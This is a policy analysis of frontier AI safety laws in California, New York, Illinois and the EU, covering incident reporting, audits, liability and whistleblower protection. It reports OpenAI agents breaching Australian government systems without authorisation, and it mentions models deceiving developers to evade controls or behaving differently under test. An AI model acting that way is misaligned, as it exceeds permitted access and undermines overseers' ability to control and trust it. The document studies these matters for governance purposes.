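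To isolate the law's effect, researchers would have to code every change by the developers it covers, before and after January 2026, and compare those changes with changes by similar developers it does not cover. Even then, EU rules and growing competition would complicate the comparison because they affected many of the same companies at about the same time.

Legislators can improve the incentive without waiting for that study. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project complains that companies write the standards by which others judge them. The group campaigns for stricter policies, but here it is describing a choice in the law's design. If a statute specified in detail what a framework must contain, a developer could not escape its duties by deleting a sentence from its framework.

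### Bad drafting and harder problems

Many of the failures in New York came from how the city wrote its law, and other governments can avoid them. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered them. They posted audits on their own sites, sometimes replacing the previous year's, because there was no central archive. The law let the agency investigate only after somebody complained. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the agency in a standard format, and that the agency keep every version public. A law on capability testing could also define its scope by something easier to verify than a company's account of its own decisions, such as the amount of computation used to train a model.

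Even with a better text, the city would have had no power over software companies based elsewhere, so a state or national government would have been better placed to act. Any legal duty that carries a penalty also gives companies a reason to be careful about what they record. Governments can reduce that effect, but doing so usually has drawbacks. Protecting those who report makes records more honest but may leave some victims without compensation. Giving the regulator more discretion allows for expert judgement but makes the rule less predictable and gives companies more to lobby over.

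Local Law 144 is therefore poor evidence that mandates in general do not work, and *Null Compliance* says researchers cannot determine whether this one reduced discrimination. The law did make more information about hiring tools public. Researchers could examine 116 audits and identify their flaws, and the Comptroller could hold a named agency responsible for weak enforcement. Employers that audited their tools voluntarily would not have had to give anyone the documents or an explanation.

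The more a practice gains when adopted voluntarily, the more of that gain a mandate can lose and still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a mandate could ensure that both companies adopted the precaution, and each would gain 1. If legal paperwork raised each company's cost from 3 to 3.5, each would still gain 0.5. But if a badly specified rule reduced the benefit of each company's precaution from 2 to 1.5, the gain would disappear even without any paperwork. The public might still be better off, because the example counts only the companies' gains.

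## What legal forms have governments used to require safety practices?

How much of a safety practice is kept when it becomes law depends partly on the kind of duty the legislature writes. A government that wants frontier developers to protect their model weights against theft could require each developer to publish a description of its security, or to write a security plan and follow it. It could set a maximum risk of theft, or specify which hardware and staff checks developers must use. It could require an outside audit. It could leave the matter to the courts, which would make a careless developer pay damages after a theft had caused harm. Or it could set a broad duty and accept compliance with a published code as one way of meeting it.

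| Legal form | What the regulator must know | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Whether the document exists and is true | How safe to be |
| Duty to have and follow a plan | Whether conduct matches the plan | What the plan promises |
| Required outcome | How to measure the result | How to achieve it |
| Prescribed method | Which method works | Very little |
| Outside audit | Whether auditors are competent and independent | Often, which auditor to hire |
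| Liability | Nothing in advance, though a court must judge the conduct afterwards | How much care to take |
| Safe harbour or code | Whether the route offered is good enough | Whether to take that route |

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when it makes sense to require companies to plan for their own risks. A regulator can prescribe a method if it knows what works and the companies are much alike. It can require an outcome if it can measure one. If it can do neither, it can still require each company to study its risks and write down how it will control them. Frontier AI fits the last case fairly well, because nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, and developers know their systems better than any official does.

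Laws that prescribe specific methods are easier to find where the aim is narrower. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative models to enable watermarking and tools that record where content came from. Developers therefore know what to build, but the state is committed to a technique whose reliability specialists dispute.

### Three states and one text

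California enacted the first US law on frontier AI safety, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois have copied most of it in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
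| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one occurred |
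| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

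A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large developers. Unless another law lets the state enforce these duties, they are nearly voluntary for a smaller developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue.

The threshold of 10^26 operations will also miss some capable models. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, whose developer claimed that it beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks after training that cost less than $6 million. New York's original bill set a second threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill also covered some cheaper models derived from covered ones.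 The final version adopted California's coverage rules instead. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may eventually need further legislation.

### What the states took from the companies

The central duty in all three laws is to have a safety framework, which companies had already invented. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable unless mitigated. According to Pistillo, the early frameworks paired such thresholds with a commitment to stall development and release if safeguards fell short.

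The states adopted the thresholds but made the commitment to stop optional. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it "approaches" thresholds and mitigations, and how it reviews them when deciding whether to release a model. It does not have to promise to stop, but if it does, the promise is enforceable until the developer rewrites it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's consent or have to convince an official that the change is justified.

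A company can also keep the plan the law requires separate from its voluntary one. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Whether a state could enforce one of Anthropic's promises therefore depends on which document contains it.

In other ways the laws go further than the voluntary frameworks did. They forbid large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks, and they give the state some information about risks from models that companies use only internally. California and Illinois also protect employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but New York's act has no such section. In California these employees can sue an employer that retaliates, and Wilson Sonsini notes that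 they can seek injunctions and lawyers' fees. The company policies that experts rated in 2024 offered employees no comparable protection.

New York changed some of California's wording to require a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which gives officials a slightly better basis for rejecting a vague document. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of supervising them, so the regulator depends less on the state's general budget. Both states require these developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state. This is registration rather than licensing, because neither state examines whether the model is safe before accepting the statement.

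The three laws narrowed incident reporting more than the experts' other measures. The surveyed experts wanted reports to include near misses, but the laws cover only four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. These three are theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

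This reporting threshold is high. Nobody died in OpenAI's breach of Australian government systems, and a similar breach of an American hospital would probably not have to be reported under any of the three laws unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth definition describes. The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois would not change that.

### Why the duty to prevent harm disappeared

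Legislators in California and New York first tried to require an outcome. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, the bill that replaced it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. PYMNTS reported that New York's original bill required safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

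Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection has some force, because nobody knows how to show that a model's risk is reasonable, and a developer could not easily predict whether a court would agree with its judgement.

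The amended law specifies which documents a company must publish and when, but it is no more specific about how safe a model has to be. The company chooses the thresholds in those documents. The attorney general has a case only if a developer departed from its plan, failed to file or report something, or misled people. In exchange for certainty, New York gave up a duty to prevent unreasonable risk, which would also have let her bring a case against a developer that faithfully followed a poor plan.

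### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois took California's text and added a yearly independent audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) treats as the Illinois law's main advance. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. She also assesses its internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the framework, and explains any material deviations. The law does not require her to test the model or judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible. If a framework requires two tests before a release and the developer runs both, she can report full compliance even if she thinks it should have run ten.

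This is much less than the pre-release model audits that experts rated highly in 2024. It is still useful because outsiders cannot currently tell whether companies follow their frameworks. It may also be more feasible than testing models, since comparing a company's conduct with its documents is closer to what auditors in other industries already do.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so even an auditor on a fixed fee has a reason to please the developer in order to be hired again. The rules do not include the random assignment, central payment and checks that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

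Auditors have stronger access rights than under New York City's hiring law. They may see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted, so officials may know little more than the public if the redactions hide the important part.

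Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the bill was amended in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should cover and how to protect confidential information. Anthropic may have had good reasons to want these points settled, but it also had an interest in an audit it could pass.

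The first Illinois audits may not reveal much, because the requirements to have a framework and to be audited begin on the same day. But most large developers will by then have had two years of practice under California's law, which should give auditors more to examine.

### Protection for companies that take an approved route

Legislators have also tried offering companies legal protection in return for safety practices, as in early versions of California's SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model. Another early version offered a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, under which a court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the victim proved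 otherwise.

The version that became law on 9 September 2026 is very different. The official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), mentions neither immunity nor a presumption. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must take steps to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, which will have to report every year. The agency must also convene working groups on standards and report to the legislature. The duty to act falls on the agency, and the digest describes no obligation for developers to hire a verification organisation and no penalty for refusing.

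An intermediate version of SB 813 would have operated only if AB 1405, a separate bill to register AI auditors, became law. The final digest has no such condition. Under the intermediate version, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, an audit could either check compliance with state law or assess a system against an "advanced safety standard". In the second kind of audit, the auditor would have judged whether the company's own standard was high enough, which an Illinois auditor can avoid doing.

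SB 813 therefore builds auditing capacity before requiring audits, which is a reasonable order because a mandate is of little use without competent auditors. But California's rules for choosing verifiers are due on the same day that Illinois developers become subject to audits, so Illinois companies will probably have to find their first auditors without those rules.

Illinois also considered a safe harbour. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. As introduced, the bill required little in exchange for a large protection. A developer that published a poor protocol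 and then acted carelessly, but not recklessly, would not have to compensate its victims.

A safe harbour is more worthwhile when the conduct it protects is demanding and somebody checks it. It is also better if it shields companies from penalties, as in the reporting rules Australia is considering, but still lets victims sue. The early version of SB 813 required certification, so it was more demanding than SB 3444, but it would have relied heavily on private certifiers whose customers were the companies seeking certificates.

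### Europe's broad duty and detailed code

The EU's AI Act combines several of these forms. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. These additional duties come closer to requiring outcomes than anything in the three state laws, because a provider must mitigate the risk as well as describe its approach.

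The Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria, which include the model's autonomy and its reach. For example, the Commission presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Coverage under the Act doesn't depend on revenue, so a small company with a powerful model could be covered in Europe and escape the main duties in California.

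The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

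The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code with companies, researchers and civil society, and published it in July 2025. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Pistillo traces how the code's drafters adopted the companies' frameworks. The second draft already required signatories to have a "Safety and Security Framework", and went further than most companies had. Signatories had to describe how a model might cause harm, define risk tiers on a scale comparable between companies where possible, and estimate when their models might reach the next tier.

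The final code kept the framework and strengthened some requirements that the American laws left out. A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may proceed with a model only if it judges the risk to be within that level. It must let qualified independent evaluators test the model unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or that it could not find suitable evaluators. It must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if nobody was injured.

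The code does not remove the weakness of duties to plan, because companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. But following the plan is no longer enough, since the Commission can argue that a signatory followed its framework and still failed to mitigate a systemic risk as the Act requires. To win that argument, the Commission would need specialists who could show why the company's judgement was wrong. A state attorney general would need far fewer specialists to act against a company that broke its promise.

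### The record so far

There is little enforcement to report, partly because most of the duties are new. Those in New York and Illinois had not taken effect by the end of 2026. The Commission's power to fine was a few months old by then, and a contested case normally takes longer. Requests for information can remain private, so the lack of a public case does not show that the Commission has been inactive.

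Of the three state laws, only California's was in force during 2026. The best-known accusation under it is The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required, which OpenAI disputes. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and no finding or fine seems to be public.

If the attorney general sued, OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous would help it less against a charge of failing to comply with its own framework than against a charge of misleading the public. SB 53 exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith from its ban on misleading the public, but it has no matching exception for failing to comply with a framework. A court would have to decide what the ambiguous passage required and whether OpenAI had done it.

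The public also can't count the incident reports that companies have filed, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous, combined information about them every year, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first annual report is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Even then, a low number of incidents could mean that little went wrong, that companies failed to report, or that the definition of an incident excluded most of what happened.

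Courts have dealt more with other AI laws. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal judges blocked Californian and Hawaiian laws on election deepfakes because they might suppress parody and satire. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI claimed that the law exposed trade secrets and compelled speech. A ruling on compelled disclosure could affect whether SB 53 is lawful, although these cases do not decide that question.

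Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is probably the larger threat. The executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress itself does not appear to have overridden these laws as of early October 2026.

The states have prepared for a federal law in different ways. California and New York can let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois can accept a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also requires equivalent independent audits. These provisions avoid duplicate requirements if Congress passes a similar law, but they would not keep the state requirements in force if Congress pre-empted them without a replacement.

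### How a voluntary standard gains force in court

A voluntary standard can matter legally even where no statute requires it. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her loss. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force because American courts may use them to decide what care was reasonable.

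In 1932, a court held a tugboat owner at fault because the tug had sailed without a working radio receiver, which was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost without it. Few tugs carried a receiver, but the court ruled that common practice in an industry does not excuse carelessness.

The judge, Learned Hand, later put the idea into a formula in another case. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

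where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Since precautions rarely remove a risk completely, P is best read as the reduction in probability. Suppose a security control costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an expected loss of $10 million, so a developer that went without it looks negligent. If it lowered the chance only to 0.8%, it would prevent $4 million, and leaving it out would be reasonable.

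Standards help because courts rarely have such numbers. A victim's lawyer could point to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework and argue that a reasonable developer would have followed it. A developer would find it harder to claim that a filter was impractical if several competitors used it. A company's own framework could also be evidence that it knew about a danger. New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits for violations of their acts, but all three state laws leave this route open by preserving rights and remedies under existing law.

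Kierans and colleagues are right that voluntary standards have some legal force, but how much is uncertain. A standard is evidence of what reasonable care requires, and a jury can decide that a company took reasonable care without following it. Much of the federal framework is also too general to settle whether a developer should have run a particular test. If a stranger uses a model to attack a hospital, a hospital suing the developer has to connect the attack to something the developer did wrong. Under nuclear law, operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, and the paper recommends the same approach for AI.

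Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them. The United States addressed this for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines compulsory insurance with a cap on what the industry must pay. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to seek federal certification. The cap would also leave victims or taxpayers to bear any loss above it, so it makes sense only if certification prevents more harm than reduced liability allows.

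The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people harmed by AI obtain evidence and prove their claims, but it abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Victims in Europe can still sue under national negligence law and rules on defective products.

### Do duties to plan work?

The best evidence comes from state pollution laws. During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories that used toxic chemicals to study their processes and plan how to use or release less. Most of these laws did not require factories to carry out their plans, and none specified which changes to make. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws, before and after they took effect.

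Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than those that didn't, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. Planning may have made managers look for savings they had overlooked, since wasted chemicals cost money. Bennear could detect the effect for only about six years. The easy improvements may have run out by then, or the yearly plan may have become routine.

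These results are encouraging for the state AI laws, but the evidence has limits. Factories reported their own releases, and only had to report a chemical if they used more than a certain amount. In later work on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline there could have come from factories that fell below that threshold and stopped reporting. States that adopted planning laws may also have differed from the rest in ways her comparison did not account for.

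AI developers also differ from factories because delaying a model usually loses them money, whereas wasting less solvent saves a factory money immediately. Public emissions figures showed whether a factory's plan had any effect, but a developer could plan for six years without anyone knowing whether catastrophic risk had fallen.

Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found formal compliance alongside a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The operators had procedures, but these did not lead anyone to pursue the question of a very large tsunami. An AI regulator that only checks whether a plan exists could easily allow the same failure.

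Some planning laws involve an independent expert. In Massachusetts, a state-licensed planner must certify each factory's plan. Illinois's auditor has a similar but narrower role, which is mainly to assess compliance with the plan.

### General principles first, specific rules later

Many of these weaknesses come from legislators' reluctance to write rules for a science that is still changing. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to keep systems safe, and add more specific rules over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but a bad one can keep an outdated test in force. Principles adapt better when the regulator doesn't yet know which conduct would be safest, and the regulator can learn what to require later by watching how companies apply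 them.

They add the condition that regulators should oversee companies closely from the start and urgently build up their own expertise. Without that, companies decide for themselves what a general principle means, and the regulator learns nothing from it. Among the laws described here, the EU's comes closest to this model, with broad duties, a more detailed code and an office that can question companies about both. The three states have given their agencies less power to judge a plan's content.

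For later rules, Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something very dangerous. To deceive its developers systematically, for example, a model would first need several simpler abilities, and each could be tested separately. Companies could start drafting the list through the Frontier Model Forum, international bodies could turn it into a formal standard, and legislators could then refer to the standard in a statute. Developers would use the same thresholds, and outsiders could check whether a developer had crossed one.

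The specific rules may never come, however. Once a light law is in force, legislators can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies that have adapted to it have a reason to resist more. SB 53 only partly addresses this risk. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, which could change who is covered, but it has no comparable duty to propose stricter safeguards or tests. The New York and Illinois agencies can recommend any change to their own state's law, and New York's can also make rules.

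The short history of these laws supports both sides. California rejected an outcome duty, New York repealed one, and SB 813 lost its certification scheme before enactment. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but by March 2026 it had delayed the law until at least June 2026. Illinois, however, built on California's lighter law, adding compulsory audits to its text only nine months after California passed it. States could no longer build on each other's laws in this way if Congress pre-empted them.

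A legislature can discourage delay by deciding in advance what happens if a regulator doesn't issue rules on time. In 1984, Congress banned the land disposal of untreated hazardous waste in stages, with each ban taking effect unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by a fixed date. Companies that would normally have fought the standards then had a reason to want them, and the agency met the final deadline in 1990. An AI law could start with each developer's own thresholds and, after three years, apply a strict default to any risk for which the regulator had not approved a common test. The default would have to be unwelcome enough to make companies cooperate, but tolerable if it took effect.

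## How do the highest-rated measures fare as government priorities?

Experts in the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues gave high ratings to incident reporting, third-party audits, whistleblower protection, risk assessment before release and externally set risk thresholds, but these measures differ greatly in what they require of a government. For each one, the government could pass a mandate now, enable others to do the work, fund the missing staff or science, pilot a requirement, or wait. Suppose first that the government has working courts, several frontier developers it can regulate and a few dozen technical specialists, as California and the EU roughly do.

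### Incident reporting: the aviation model

Aviation has two reporting systems that collect different information. An American airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately if an accident kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft. It must also immediately report certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. NTSB investigators then examine the wreckage and flight recorders, and the board publishes a probable cause. The board cannot fine anyone, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

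Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also confidentially report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it and removes names before sharing reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

The confidential system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

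Mandatory reports give a nearly complete count of the worst events, partly because a crash is hard to hide. Confidential reports cover far more small failures and often explain why someone made a mistake. But researchers can't use them to calculate how often such mistakes happen, because people choose whether to report.

The American state laws on frontier AI resemble the mandatory system, since most of the incidents they cover involve death, injury or catastrophe. The surveyed experts wanted reports to include near misses, but the laws have no equivalent of NASA's system for collecting them. A pilot knows what she did, but the best record of an AI near miss is often a log that belongs to the company, so a government could not simply copy NASA's system. The body collecting near misses would need reports from companies as well as individuals, and would have to withhold those reports from enforcement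 staff. In 2023 Australia's government planned something similar for ransomware, requiring businesses to report attacks on a "no fault, no liability" basis, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia ups ante on cyber security*.

### What a reporting duty would have changed in the Medicare case

OpenAI's breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is a good test case for a reporting duty because the dates are public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November 2026.

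| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the agency taking the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of the breach | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

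California's law requires a report within 15 days of discovery for the incidents it covers. If the same deadline had applied here and OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, its report would have been due on 27 August, 14 days before it sent the email. With a 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due 26 days before the email. Both gaps could be larger, because OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have found it somewhat earlier.

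Better monitoring would have saved more time, because OpenAI took eight weeks to notice the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitored models in real time during tests. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Australia would have learned of the earlier breach about 81 days sooner if OpenAI had been as fast in June. But OpenAI was under heavy political pressure by October, and a company that nobody is watching may not react as quickly.

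The deadline would still have been useful. Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform people "even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said that the company was trying to devise its own standard for disclosure and that a law could supply one (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). If the law had required a short first report, with details to follow, OpenAI would not have had to decide whether to wait for the facts.

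The law would also need a trigger that doesn't depend on serious harm. Services Australia graded the breach "low" in impact, so a duty limited to serious harm would not have covered it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the same gap in California's law and says that the law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, considers the gap a mistake. A better trigger would be any unauthorised access by a developer's model to someone else's system, whether or not it does damage. The Australian recommendation, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is closer to this because it names "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents".

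A broad trigger costs more, mainly because companies have to search for incidents. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, a rate of more than $180 million a year. Few smaller developers could afford that, so a law should let them store less data or monitor fewer, more restricted tests instead of searching everything afterwards. A broad trigger could also send regulators more reports than they can read.

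Australia struggled to handle a single report. Almost 36 hours passed before the agency's cybersecurity staff opened OpenAI's email in a daily sweep of the public inbox. Checking the flaw took until after the weekend, and the vulnerable portal stayed online until the evening of 15 September. A 2024 audit had rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. A staffed reporting centre that could alert the right agency at night would have saved several of the nine days, even without a new duty on OpenAI.

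Governments can also have reasons to keep quiet. Before the breach became public, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to disclose it without mutual consent. Waiting until the flaw was fixed made sense for security, but ministers' staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A reporting law should therefore set a date by which the government must publish at least a summary.

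Incident reporting is the best candidate for an immediate mandate. After an OpenAI agent breached a government website in Australia, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, so the developer may be the only source of information about an incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has described Australia's new reporting duty as mandatory (CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*), but HeadTopics reports that the deadline is still unclear.

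### Third-party audits

Audits need much more preparation, because a law would have to settle who may audit a model, how much they may see and what happens after a bad result. The experts who rated audits so highly in 2024 were rating audits with fairly deep access. The definition they saw gave auditors a service for fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples) or other suitable technical means.

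Fine-tuning matters because a model that refuses to explain how to culture a virus may still be able to. An auditor who can only send it questions is mostly testing the refusals, while one who can train them away learns what someone who stole the model could get from it. Access to the model's internals and training records may also help an auditor judge whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. However, deeper access increases the harm that a careless or dishonest auditor could do.

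Requiring an audit before every major release may take fewer auditors than people expect. If ten developers each released four major models a year and each audit occupied a team for six weeks, the audits would take 240 team-weeks, enough work for five or six teams working 46 weeks a year. With 15 people in each team, the industry would need 80 to 90 auditors. It would be harder to find people who understand both machine learning and a field such as virology, and who are not hoping for a job with the developer. Releases also tend to cluster. If four developers were ready in the same month, some would wait weeks for an auditor, and this delay is probably the main side effect of the requirement.

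Australia plans to assign the job of independent assessment to its AI Safety Institute, which opened only in early 2026. The Australian Computer Society questioned the staffing, asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age). The question is fair, although the society publishes Information Age and represents technology workers, who would benefit from the hiring.

Experts seem to care a good deal about whether auditors are accredited. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked who should verify whether a system has crossed a risk threshold, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Accredited third parties averaged 1.28, state bodies 0.89 and the companies themselves 0.79. The option that allowed third parties to be "unaccredited or accredited" averaged only 0.46. Creating an accreditation scheme would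 therefore be a sensible early step, and it costs much less than running the audits.

However, accreditation is difficult without agreed methods. The same respondents agreed that the limits of existing model tests make it hard to set thresholds based on capabilities (1.21 on average). People in the private sector were less convinced, averaging 0.67 against 1.46 for everyone else. They may know of better tests that they have not published, or they may be overconfident in their own work.

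The best next step is to fund testing methods and pilot deep-access audits with a few developers, including some that did not volunteer. The pilots should assign auditors to companies, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Light disclosure rules can also put some pressure on companies in the meantime. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that developers in California must say in their reports on new models whether they used third-party evaluators. Buyers can therefore see which developers did not, but they learn little about how good the evaluators were.

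Legal protection for outside researchers, which Romanosky and colleagues favour, would allow useful scrutiny before there are enough accredited auditors. Governments can also require checks on whether a company follows its own safety framework, as Illinois will, sooner than they can require audits of the models.

### Whistleblower protection

A regulator can enforce a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers even if it can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Employment tribunals and courts routinely decide whether a company dismissed someone for raising a complaint, and the evidence is much the same whether the employee worked on aircraft brakes or language models. Whistleblowers also supply technical knowledge. Officials still need specialists to evaluate the disclosures, but only in the cases that reach them.

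A whistleblower law would forbid retaliation, cancel any contract terms that stop staff from talking to the authorities, and set up a secure channel for reports. It should cover contractors as well as employees, since contractors often do testing. If it also lets whistleblowers sue, as California's does, the state does not have to bring every case itself.

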